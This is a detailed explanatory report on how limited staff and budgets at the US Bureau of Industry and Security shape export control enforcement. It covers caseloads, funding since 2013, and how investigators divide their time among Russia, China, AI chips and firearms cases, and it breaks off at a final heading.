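# How limited staff shapes US export control enforcement and the cases it pursues

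## Who enforces US export controls, and how does a suspected violation become a case?

An export control forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without their government's permission, usually a licence. Three American departments share most of the licensing. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury Department restricts exports as part of economic sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Radars and advanced computer chips are typical dual-use items. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the dual-use licensing.

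BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most American exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they plan to do with it. A shipment that could go freely to most buyers in a country may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The rules still apply after goods leave the United States. A Malaysian firm that resells an American server to China is making a "reexport" and may need a licence, just as an American seller would. The EAR also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the goods have never been in the United States. This matters a good deal for chips, because the vast majority of chip production takes place offshore, as Kevin Kurland, then a deputy assistant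 secretary at BIS, told senators in April 2024 (*Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2025).

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended these rules to advanced computing chips, including those used for AI, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Since then companies have needed a licence to sell such chips to China. The aim is to keep China from getting chips that could help it build AI-powered military systems, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee accepts the aim but complains about the timing, saying BIS acted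 only after it emerged that American technology had gone into China's hypersonic weapons.

The range of chips that need an export licence has changed since 2022. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which exporters could previously ship without a licence, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. An investigator therefore has to establish which chip someone shipped, and when, before determining whether there was a violation.

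### The two halves of BIS

Export Administration, one half of BIS, writes the rules and decides on licence applications, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Export Enforcement, the other half, investigates people who break the rules. They have separate budgets and staff. GAO counted 218 funded positions in Export Administration and 247 in Export Enforcement in fiscal year 2024. BIS also has a newer office, with about a hundred positions, that guards American communications networks and vehicles against hostile foreign technology and has no part in traditional export control.

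So "BIS staff" can refer to people with quite different jobs. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Rick Scott asked Kurland why BIS approved so many licences for China. Kurland answered that he was "on the export enforcement side of the house" and that the other side handled licensing.

The separation is not complete, though, because one of Export Enforcement's two main offices does a lot of work for the licensing side.

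The Office of Export Enforcement employs the criminal investigators. Its special agents carry firearms, make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and can seize goods about to leave the country illegally. They work from nine field offices and a number of smaller posts, many of them desks inside FBI offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)* describes the office as the only federal law enforcement agency devoted exclusively to export control laws.

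The analysts work in the Office of Enforcement Analysis. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)*, one division develops leads and supports the agents' cases, while another selects foreign buyers for end-use checks, in which American officials visit a buyer to verify who it is and what has happened to the goods. The office also runs the export control officers, the agents at embassies and consulates who make most of these visits, and researches foreign parties in licence applications so that licensing officers know whom they are dealing with. This licensing work uses enforcement staff time but produces no cases.

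A third, specialised office enforces rules against joining foreign boycotts. Its work lies outside chip smuggling.

### The other agencies

Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which it does through federal prosecutors' offices around the country and a specialist section in Washington for counterintelligence and export control. BIS agents take their evidence to these prosecutors, who decide whether to pursue the case.

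Other agencies investigate alongside BIS. The FBI investigates foreign intelligence activity, which often includes covertly buying technology. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, enforces more than 400 criminal statutes, including the export laws. It is far larger than BIS's enforcement arm. James Mancuso, then an assistant director at HSI, told the Senate hearing that it had more than 6,800 special agents and that its counterproliferation programme had opened over 1,500 investigations in the previous year. Only a fraction of those agents work on exports, but they give the government more enforcement capacity than BIS has alone.

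Customs and Border Protection inspects cargo at the ports and can hold suspicious shipments, which BIS agents train its outbound officers to recognise. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers economic sanctions and can penalise violators itself, so it becomes involved in cases where the buyer is subject to both sanctions and export controls. Another Treasury bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, passes on banks' reports of suspicious payments.

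To keep agencies from separately pursuing the same smuggler, HSI runs an Export Enforcement Coordination Center, where investigators from more than 20 agencies can check whether someone else already has a case, according to Kurland's (2024) written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*. Since February 2023, Justice and BIS have also led a Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which puts prosecutors and agents from several agencies into local teams. The technologies it covers include AI.

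### From a suspicion to a lead

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user, use or country. For example, an American company might sell servers full of controlled chips to a trading firm in Malaysia, which then sends them on to China without a licence. Prosecutors alleged a similar pattern in March 2026, when they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS agents co-led the investigation.

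At first nobody in the government knows about the Malaysian sale. American shipping records show only a delivery to Malaysia, because the onward leg produces no American export filing. Someone has to notice that the buyer is odd. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds such signs in export paperwork, end-use checks and tips from industry. Kurland told the senators that BIS had also been turning banks' suspicious activity reports into enforcement leads on Chinese evasion. The exporter may also submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a company's own report that it may have broken the rules. BIS strongly encourages these disclosures and treats them as a reason for a lighter penalty. A company that discovers it made a careless sale therefore has some reason to report it, though a deliberate smuggler has very little.

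At this stage, a staff shortage can prevent a case from starting. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the specialists who pick end-use checks searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. If none of them gets to the record of the Malaysian delivery, it produces no lead, and the missed lead does not appear in any statistics.

When information looks serious enough, BIS opens a lead, a preliminary inquiry into whether someone may have broken the rules and whether to open a criminal or an administrative case. Some events should produce a lead automatically. For example, if an officer visits the Malaysian firm and finds signs that the servers have gone elsewhere, the visit gets an "unfavourable" rating, and BIS guidance requires a specialist to open a lead unless one already exists.

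That step sometimes fails. The inspector general's auditors reviewed all 38 unfavourable checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and found no lead attached to seven of them. BIS officials attributed the gaps to other action that staff had taken or to a lack of oversight. They blamed a heavy workload for a different lapse, in which staff were slow to add buyers whom officers could not verify to an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of licence applications. Staff made the entry more than a year late for 23 of the 94 such checks and had not made it at all for another 15. Staff also failed to nominate a company with no trace of an office in Hong Kong for a public warning list, and supervisors attributed that omission to staff turnover. Too few people and loose supervision both seem to have contributed to these failures, but the audit does not show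 how much each mattered.

### From a lead to a case

If the lead holds up, the Office of Export Enforcement opens a case and assigns it to an agent. In the Malaysian example, the agent would want the server maker's emails, the payment records and proof of where the machines ended up, much of it in countries where an American subpoena has no force. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says cases usually take four to five years from opening to closing. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during the audit period and had closed seven. That is weak evidence of neglect, because nearly all of the cases were too recent to have finished, but it does show how long a case can stay open. An agent who takes on a new chip case may still be working on others opened years earlier.

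The number of agents probably matters most directly here. Peters (2026), the head of Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee that Export Enforcement's resources were "spread thin" and that it had responded by concentrating on the areas where enforcement was likely to deter most. A lead outside those areas may wait for an agent or never get one.

BIS can act before a case ends. Agents can detain a shipment at the port. The bureau can also issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a party off from American exports when BIS sees an imminent violation, or start the process of adding the foreign firm to the Entity List. These measures are much quicker than a prosecution, but they do nothing about servers already in China, and a listed trading firm can reappear under another name.

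### How a case ends

The next step depends largely on what the exporter knew. A criminal prosecution requires a wilful violation, but administrative penalties do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore use administrative penalties in a much wider range of circumstances, as its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2016) points out. If the server maker's managers knew that the machines were going on to China, the agents will probably take the case to the Justice Department. If the managers merely overlooked warning signs, an administrative case is more likely. The same conduct can lead to both criminal and administrative cases.

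On the criminal side, prosecutors must first accept the case, then bring charges and secure a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors are short of people and tools too. Eun Young Choi, then a deputy assistant attorney general, told the Senate hearing that a single sanctions case had involved several petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and that her department was "at our wit's end" over resources for this kind of analysis. She also said that many of the people behind these networks live in places such as China and Hong Kong, where it is hard for American courts to reach them, a problem that more staff would not solve.

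An administrative case is a civil proceeding within the Commerce Department. The director of the Office of Export Enforcement can open one with a charging letter under the federal regulation *Institution of administrative enforcement proceedings* (eCFR). BIS often sends the company a draft of the letter first, and many companies settle. If the company doesn't settle, the case can go before an administrative law judge. The company may have to pay a fine or lose its right to export. For less serious violations, BIS can settle for a suspended ban, which takes effect only if the company fails to meet conditions such as staff training.

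Most matters that draw a formal response from BIS end in a warning letter, which tells a company that it may have broken the rules and urges it to comply, but carries no penalty. According to its annual report, BIS issued 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, compared with 53 completed administrative actions and 65 criminal convictions. A warning letter is the proper response to a minor or technical breach, but the published totals do not show how many of the 455 were for such breaches, so they do not prove that BIS lets serious cases go for lack of staff.

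The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also close a case without taking action. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, its guidance on how it responds to violations, lists three grounds: there is too little evidence, there was no violation, or the conduct was too minor to warrant a response. A lack of investigators is not one of them. A case that an agent never had time to work would presumably be closed for too little evidence or stay open, and an outsider could not tell it from a case that a full investigation had failed to prove.

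## How many people enforce the controls, and how much work do they have?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 criminal investigators in 2025, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. They worked from headquarters and 30 other locations around the country, which averaged at most five investigators each. BIS reported that each agent was handling more than 20 cases at a time.

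Other headcounts for export enforcement are higher because they include analysts and support staff as well as agents. Some count funded positions, which are jobs that Congress has paid for, filled or vacant. Others count full-time equivalents, each of which is a year's worth of work, so two people who each work half the year count as one.

Export Enforcement can have far fewer staff than funded posts. In fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), it had 247 funded positions but only 203 full-time equivalents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). Part of the difference was ordinary hiring lag, because BIS funded some new posts for only part of the year. At the end of fiscal 2024, GAO found 52 of BIS's 585 posts vacant, spread evenly across the bureau. If Export Enforcement had its share of the vacancies, it had roughly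 225 to 230 people in post, and about two-thirds of them were criminal investigators.

### Budgets and posts since 2013

BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, an increase of about half after inflation, but export enforcement grew by less. GAO found that more than half of BIS's new posts went to the separate office that guards communications networks and vehicles, while the licensing side gained one post in eleven years. Export Enforcement grew more than licensing, from 171 posts to 247.

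Congress paid for some of this growth through a $22 million supplementary appropriation in response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. BIS used the money to create 57 temporary jobs and later moved nearly all of the staff into vacant permanent posts, including 26 in Export Enforcement. About a tenth of Export Enforcement's posts in 2024 were therefore filled through the Russia response, though the people in them may now work on other matters.

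Most of the figures for 2026 and 2027 below come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, the July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee by Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS. The 2025 figure for Export Enforcement comes from its head, Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*.

| Fiscal year | BIS budget ($ million) | Export Enforcement budget ($ million) | Export Enforcement funded posts | Export Enforcement full-time equivalents |
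|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 94 | – | 171 | – |
| 2022 | 163 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 191 | 86 | 247 | 203 |
| 2024 | 191 | 86 | 247 | 240 (planned) |
| 2025 | 191 | 87 | – | – |
| 2026 | 235 | 122 | 299 | – |
| 2027 (requested) | 450 | 301 | 669 | – |

Money was tighter than it looks in the three flat years in the middle of the table. In early 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calculated that Export Enforcement would need $93.5 million in 2025 to keep its existing 247 posts, because of pay rises, rent and the full-year cost of recent hires. Export Enforcement got $87 million, about $6.5 million less, at a time when chip smuggling was becoming a prominent concern. BIS as a whole had asked for $223 million for 2025 and stayed at $191 million.

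The first large increase came in 2026, but it was much smaller than BIS had wanted. BIS had requested a total budget of $303 million, with 226 more posts for Export Enforcement, 193 of them for agents. The House Appropriations Committee backed the full amount in *House Report 119-272*. Its Senate counterpart offered $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, and Export Enforcement got 52 more posts than it had in 2024.

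BIS probably did not turn all 52 posts into working staff within the year. When Peters testified in late February 2026, almost five months into the fiscal year, he thanked Congress for having "recently" provided the money. BIS had assumed in its request that 226 new posts would yield only 176 full-time equivalents in their first year. At that ratio, 52 posts would yield about 40, and a late start would reduce that number.

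The number of officials abroad has also risen. BIS counted 12 overseas officers in its 2026 request, while Kessler put the number at 25 in July 2026 and asked for 65. He was comparing budgets, so the 25 may include unfilled posts.

### Money withheld and staff lost

According to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget announced in March 2025 that it would block roughly $3 billion in federal funds, including about $20 million for BIS, or 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget. Congress had labelled the money as emergency spending, and the dispute was over whether the president could accept some of the law's emergency items and refuse others.

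The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes objections from members of both parties. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, jointly challenged the budget office's authority to do this. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that the law had always let a president take all or none of the emergency money. Six Democratic senators called the decision "illegal and reckless" and asked how it would affect BIS's operations.

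The effect on enforcement is hard to see in the budget figures. A proportionate share of the cut would have cost Export Enforcement about $9 million, yet the $87 million Peters reported for 2025 is slightly more than it had in 2024. Either BIS took the cut elsewhere or Peters was reporting the amount Congress had approved, not what his staff could spend. The administration does not seem to have been trying to shrink BIS in particular, since the freeze covered many agencies and by July BIS was seeking a 59 percent increase.

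BIS was losing staff as well as money. Several senior people left, and estimates put turnover at about 19 percent. Agents may not have left at that rate, but if they did, an office of 150 agents would need to recruit 28 or 29 a year to stay the same size. Departures probably do more damage here than in most offices because export cases stay open for a long time. An agent who leaves will nearly always hand unfinished investigations to someone who already has a full caseload and has to learn them from the file.

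In 2025 the administration reassigned many federal agents to immigration enforcement, including agents from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), one of BIS's partners, which has a much larger workforce. It is unclear how many of the reassigned agents had been working on export cases, but HSI adds less to export enforcement if its agents are assigned to other work.

### The 2027 request in Congress

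For 2027 the administration requested $450 million for BIS, nearly double the 2026 level, and most of the increase would go to Export Enforcement. The request includes nearly $152 million for 290 more agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists another 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, along with 40 more export control officers abroad, in *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). The agents, specialists and 57 posts already add up to the 370 new positions in the request, so they presumably include the officers abroad.

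Congress had not approved this money by early December 2026, although both appropriations committees had proposed generous funding. The House committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give BIS the full $450 million while cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by 8.8 percent, according to the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. On 12 November the Senate committee published a draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), with $414.2 million for BIS, but had not yet debated or amended it.

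The two figures are much closer than they were a year earlier, when the House committee's was $92 million higher. This suggests that BIS will eventually get a large increase, but the timing is unclear.

The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reported its passage on 1 September. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that neither chamber had finished the annual spending bills by the end of November and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. A stopgap normally keeps agencies at their existing funding, which for BIS means the $235 million rate. The administration has reportedly suggested extending the stopgap to 31 March. BIS would then be halfway through the fiscal year before it could count on money for any of the 370 posts, and it would still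 have to recruit people to fill them.

### What adds to the work

Chip controls are only one reason the workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown. BIS officials told GAO that they have to enforce the controls that followed the invasion of Ukraine and examine exports to China more closely. They also cited exports of certain firearms, which BIS took over from the State Department in March 2020, and a 2018 law that gave BIS further duties, such as identifying emerging technologies that may need controls. BIS told Congress in 2024 that leads and cases had risen significantly as a direct result of this wider jurisdiction.

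BIS has continued to issue new rules. On 15 November 2026, it announced controls on remote access to advanced chips, meant to stop users from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. Violations could be hard to investigate because, unlike server smuggling, remote access doesn't require anyone to ship hardware across a border. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Other parts of the government can therefore add to BIS's work within days, but BIS has to wait for Congress to add to its staff.

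Agents and analysts also do a lot of work that never becomes a case. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted more than 3,000 outreach, liaison and "direct-action" activities and over 700 detentions of goods by Export Enforcement in the last fiscal year before its 2026 budget request. Some of this work may prevent violations with fewer resources than an investigation would need, but it still takes staff time.

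A shortage of specialists outside Export Enforcement is a further bottleneck. To prove a violation, an agent needs a specialist from Export Administration to establish that the item required a licence, and the specialist may later have to testify about it. In 2025, 33 of these specialists supported about 150 investigators and also dealt with administrative cases. Kessler told Congress that June that he would use extra money partly to hire more of them, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). The 2027 request includes 38. If only agents were hired, cases could end up waiting for specialists instead.

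### Cases per agent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two figures for its average caseload in the same 2026 request. The summary lists 26 cases per agent plus 19 leads, while a later passage lists 23 cases per "field agent". A former head of a BIS field office has estimated about 30 cases. By comparison, BIS said, FBI and HSI agents who work on similar export matters typically handle six to ten cases each.

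If an agent has 1,800 working hours a year after holidays and leave, 26 cases would get about 69 hours each, assuming the agent has no other work. Spending one day on each of the 19 leads would reduce that to 63 hours, or about a week and a half of work per case per year. With 30 cases, each would get 60 hours before the agent looked at any leads. An FBI agent with eight cases could give each of them 225 hours.

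If one of the 26 cases were a serious chip case, like the Malaysian example described earlier, two months of full-time work on it would take about 300 hours. That would leave 54 hours for each of the other 25.

In practice no agent would divide the time so evenly. Some cases sit for months while a foreign government considers a request for records or a prosecutor decides whether to proceed, and others get very little attention. If a case stays open for four and a half years, an agent with 26 cases has to close about six a year to keep the caseload from growing.

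BIS told Congress that 193 more agents would bring its average down to the six to ten cases that FBI and HSI agents handle. If the current 150 agents have 23 cases each, 343 agents would share 3,450 cases, or about ten each, which is the top of that range. If they have 26 each, the new average would be more than eleven. The average would be lower if some of the 150 investigators carry no cases, because there would be fewer cases to share. Congress funded only 52 new posts of all kinds. Even if all of them went to agents and nobody opened extra cases, the average would fall only from 23 to about 17.

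These comparisons are imperfect because cases differ enormously in size. A careless shipment by a small exporter counts as one case, and so does a billion-dollar smuggling ring. BIS also works many cases jointly with the FBI and HSI, and if several agencies count the same investigation, BIS's agents may be doing only part of the work on some of their 26 cases. The gap between 23 or 26 cases and six to ten is wide enough that BIS's agents probably have more work than their counterparts, but not necessarily three times as much.

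### Kessler's testimony

In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He said enforcement officials were "overburdened", with more cases and leads than they could handle and more than their counterparts elsewhere. He added that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

Kessler was defending the 2027 budget request, so he had good reason to describe his staff as overworked. His last remark is hard to take literally, because two orders of magnitude would mean about 30,000 posts and he was asking for 669. He also gave no new caseload figures. Peters had told Congress in February that the volume of misuse was outpacing BIS's resources, but both officials belong to the same leadership and were making the same case, so their statements hardly count as separate confirmation.

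There is still reason to believe that Export Enforcement is short of people. BIS was reporting rising leads and cases in early 2024, under the previous administration, and the inspector general's auditors found overdue work that staff blamed on their workload. But there is no independent measure of how large the shortage is.

BIS has not produced such an estimate either. It would need to set out what tasks the staff do, how often they do them and how long each one takes, and BIS last attempted this for the whole bureau in 2016. That assessment recommended a plan for growth from 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and BIS officials could not say what had happened to it because the employees who worked on it had left. By mid-2025 BIS was working out its staffing needs one year at a time, as part of its budget requests. GAO recommended a long-term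 workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. Until BIS has one, Congress has little basis for judging whether 669 posts would be too many or too few.

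## Do enforcement staff spend nearly all their time on Russia and China?

BIS does not publish how its enforcement staff divide their time, so outsiders cannot test this claim directly. The information it does publish suggests that Russia and China take up a large part of the work, but not nearly all of it. In fiscal year 2025, cases involving the two countries accounted for about two in five of the criminal convictions that BIS listed, slightly fewer than firearms smuggling did.

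### The "100 percent" remark

The best-known version of the claim comes from Matthew Borman, then deputy assistant secretary for export administration at BIS. *'An Act of War'* (Palmer, 2023), a New York Times Magazine article, quoted him as saying that BIS spent "100 percent" of its time on Russia sanctions, another 100 percent on China and another 100 percent on all its other work. That adds up to 300 percent, so Borman was joking about having too much to do. Even if the three parts are treated as equal shares of BIS's actual time, a third of it goes to work other than Russia sanctions and China.

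Borman worked on the licensing side of BIS. Palmer placed the remark after describing that side's workload, with licence applications up from about 10,000 a year in the 1990s to 40,000 and an Entity List of 662 pages. In a 2024 Federal News Network interview, *This fed is helping stop weapons from going towards Russia’s war efforts*, Borman described his job as deciding what to restrict, writing the rules and persuading allies to match them. Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, he went to Brussels expecting two days of talks on export controls and stayed a week. He mentioned enforcement only as something that comes after the controls are in place.

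Borman's "we" may have meant the whole bureau, but he was not reporting how investigators spent their hours. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quoted the remark in 2024 as evidence that BIS risked being overwhelmed. It then argued that weak funding for enforcement was letting smugglers evade the controls, with AI chips as its example. Both claims may be right, but the remark supports only the claim that BIS risked being overwhelmed.

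### What enforcement officials have said

The closest statement from the enforcement side came in 2024, when Kurland, the deputy head of Export Enforcement, testified that the "overwhelming majority" of the 1,500 or so end-use checks in 2023 were aimed at Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries or at exports that might be diverted within or to China. He also said about 80 percent of that year's additions to the Entity List involved Chinese, Russian or Iranian parties. Most nominations for the list come from Export Enforcement's analysts, so this gives some idea of which countries their research focused on.

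Unlike the popular claim, Kurland's statement includes Iran and covers only checks and listings, not criminal investigations. It also doesn't separate AI chips from other items. A visit to a Malaysian company suspected of passing servers to China would count towards the overwhelming majority he describes.

Matthew Axelrod, who ran Export Enforcement under the Biden administration, similarly told a Senate committee that the government was "hyper-focused" on keeping sensitive American goods from China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. At a House hearing, he asked for more agents for investigations "particularly involving China and Russia", as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* reported. These remarks show his priorities, but his staff could still have spent much of their time on other work.

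Kurland's priorities included firearms trafficking and AI, which he named first among the technologies BIS was targeting. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* reports that more than 85 percent of BIS cases came to involve a priority technology, use or user, but the priorities are so broad that this figure doesn't measure the share of cases involving Russia and China.

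### The Russia share of end-use checks

Auditors have counted the Russia share of only one activity, end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 2,988 checks in BIS's case system for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The system listed 676 of them, about 23 percent, as mainly related to Russia or Belarus.

Russia-related checks rose from 174 in 2022 to 502 in 2023, which the two-year average does not show. GAO reports a total of 1,509 checks for 2023. If both agencies counted the same way, the Russia share rose from about 12 percent to 33 percent. That is a large shift for a programme with about a dozen officers abroad, and it happened as the AI chip controls were taking effect.

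Still, two-thirds of the checks in 2023 were mainly about something other than Russia. Kurland said BIS had completed over 130 checks in China in about a year. Adding those to the Russia checks gives roughly 630, or 42 percent of the total. If an "overwhelming majority" means at least four in five, nearly 600 more checks must have concerned Iran or the diversion of goods to China through other countries. That is possible, but neither Kurland nor the auditors gave figures that confirm it.

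### Cases by country

The best public evidence on investigations is the case lists in the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report for fiscal year 2025. They name 63 of the 65 people and companies convicted that year (a court sealed the other two sentencings) and describe all 53 administrative actions. The table sorts these cases by destination, with a separate row for firearms cases involving destinations other than Russia.

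| Destination or type of case | Criminal convictions | Administrative actions | Civil penalties ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 10 | 18 | 5.4 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 8 | 3 | 100.1 |
| Both Russia and China | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stolen government equipment sent to Mexico and Hong Kong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Iran | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Firearms and ammunition for other countries | 28 | 20 | 0 |
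| Everything else | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 53 | 108.1 |

Firearms smuggling, mostly to Mexico and the Caribbean, led to the most convictions, with 28 compared to 24 for Russia and China combined. It also led to the most administrative actions, with Russia close behind. But China accounted for about 93 percent of the civil penalties, almost entirely because of one $95 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which had supplied chip design technology to a Chinese military university.

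None of the 63 convictions was for smuggling AI chips. The closest were the convictions of Cadence and of a person who sent chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company. Timing explains part of this, since cases usually take four to five years and the AI chip controls were not quite three years old when the fiscal year ended. But the main Russia controls were only about eight months older, and some Russia cases had already reached sentencing. Police arrested Nikolay Goltsev in October 2023 for buying electronics on behalf of Russian customers, and a court sentenced him in February 2025. American agents could reach Goltsev's group more easily than they can reach many chip smugglers, because it worked through companies in Brooklyn.

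### Why cases are a poor measure of hours

One of the 18 Russia actions in the table is a January 2025 amendment in which BIS corrected the address in an existing order against the airline Azur Air. It counts as one action, as does the Cadence settlement, which dealt with 61 alleged violations.

Ten of the Russia actions were orders of this sort against airlines, nearly all of them renewals. All 20 of the firearms actions were export bans that BIS imposed on people who had already been convicted in court. Both kinds presumably take much less work than building a new case. Counting convictions can also be misleading. The five people in the Mexico and Hong Kong row were all sentenced on the same day for the same theft scheme, so their convictions probably came from one investigation.

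The lists also don't show how much of the work BIS did. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives often works on gun cases, and it started at least one that Kurland described to the Senate. The former field-office head who put the typical caseload at 30 told Export Compliance Daily that BIS might not be leading all of them. If BIS agents play a supporting role in many firearms cases, the 28 convictions overstate the time they spend on guns.

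Investigations that fail or never finish don't appear in the lists, though they may take a lot of time. The lists probably leave out more work on China than on firearms, because a gun smuggler in Texas is easier to arrest than a broker in Shenzhen, and an agent could spend two years on the broker without getting a conviction.

If cases involving Russia and China had taken 90 percent of the hours behind the 63 convictions, each of the 24 convictions in those cases would have needed, on average, almost 15 times as many hours as each of the other 39. For a two-thirds share, each would have needed a little over three times as many. A threefold difference is easy to believe because so much of the evidence in these cases is abroad, but a fifteenfold difference is much harder to believe. However, this rough calculation leaves out all the work that did not end in a conviction.

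The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 290 Russia and Belarus cases opened over two years, which also suggests that Russia does not dominate the caseload. Even if all of them were still open in 2025, they would have made up only about 8 percent of the roughly 3,450 cases agents had then. BIS has no doubt opened more since the audit period, but it would have needed a great many more for them to make up most of the caseload.

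### AI chips are part of the China work

Enforcement staff can be busy with China and still spend much of their time on AI chips, because the chip controls are aimed at China. The think tank CNAS (2025) treats AI chip smuggling as a flow of chips to China, and an agent who traces servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen is working on a China case. BIS agents could spend all their time on China while working only on AI chip smuggling. People who claim that staff are busy with Russia and China usually conclude that little time is left for AI chips, but the time spent on China doesn't support that conclusion.

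Chip cases compete with other China cases for staff time. The China convictions in 2025 involved toxins and chemicals, night-vision equipment, accelerometers, imaging instruments and stolen trade secrets, as well as chipmaking equipment and chip design software. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* points out that semiconductors are one of hundreds of categories that BIS has to police, and AI chips are a small part of that category. Moving an agent from a toxins case to a server case would not change the share of time spent on China.

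Russia enforcement competes more directly for staff time. BIS had to start enforcing the Russia controls and the AI chip controls in the same year, with largely the same people. As Russia checks increased in 2023, they took up visits that officers could otherwise have made to chip buyers.

Russia and China cases overlap because some smuggling routes to Russia run through China. Maxim Marchenko used shell companies in Hong Kong to get American micro-displays to Russia, and BIS fined the machine-tool maker Haas over shipments to listed parties in both countries. In early 2024 BIS had one export control officer in Hong Kong and two in Beijing. Those three had to cover Russian procurement networks and AI chips along with everything else, so a Russia check in Hong Kong could displace a chip check there. But an officer who learns how Hong Kong shell companies are used in one kind of smuggling will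 recognise the same methods in the other.

The same staff also handle firearms and Iran cases. People debating how staff spend their time tend to leave out firearms, perhaps because those who follow chip policy rarely look at gun cases. If agents spend even a fifth of their time on gun cases, that equals the work of 30 investigators, but moving those agents to chip cases would mean fewer investigations of guns bound for Mexico and Haiti.

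### Signs of a shift since 2025

BIS has given AI chips much more public attention since 2025. In May 2025 it published guidance for companies on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. The Super Micro indictment, which BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, followed in March 2026. The Commerce Department justified its 2027 budget request partly by the need to stop semiconductors from reaching China, according to Roll Call. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a recent run of enforcement actions over AI chips, but also calls such enforcement a consistent priority across recent administrations. Some of these cases probably began well before the change of administration in January 2025.

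Some Russia work seems to have shrunk. Kurland reported that BIS had issued or renewed 26 denial orders against Russian and Belarusian airlines in a year, compared with the ten airline actions in fiscal 2025. BIS now renews these orders for a year at a time, while a new order lasts 180 days, so longer renewals could explain much of the drop. BIS also added 142 parties to the Entity List in 2025, far fewer than the 465 that GAO counted for 2023. Much of the 2023 total came from the response to the invasion of Ukraine. The examples BIS gives for 2025 are suppliers of high-performance computing, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and Iranian drones, with no mention of Russia.

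The number of parties losing their export privileges because of firearms crimes has also fallen. Kurland counted more than 80 in an earlier year, four times as many as in fiscal 2025.

All of this is consistent with a shift from Russia towards China and chips, but BIS has not published the figures that would show it. BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, 22 percent more than in 2023. Its annual report does not break them down by country or item, so Russia's share could have fallen back to a tenth or stayed at a third.

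### Records that would settle the question

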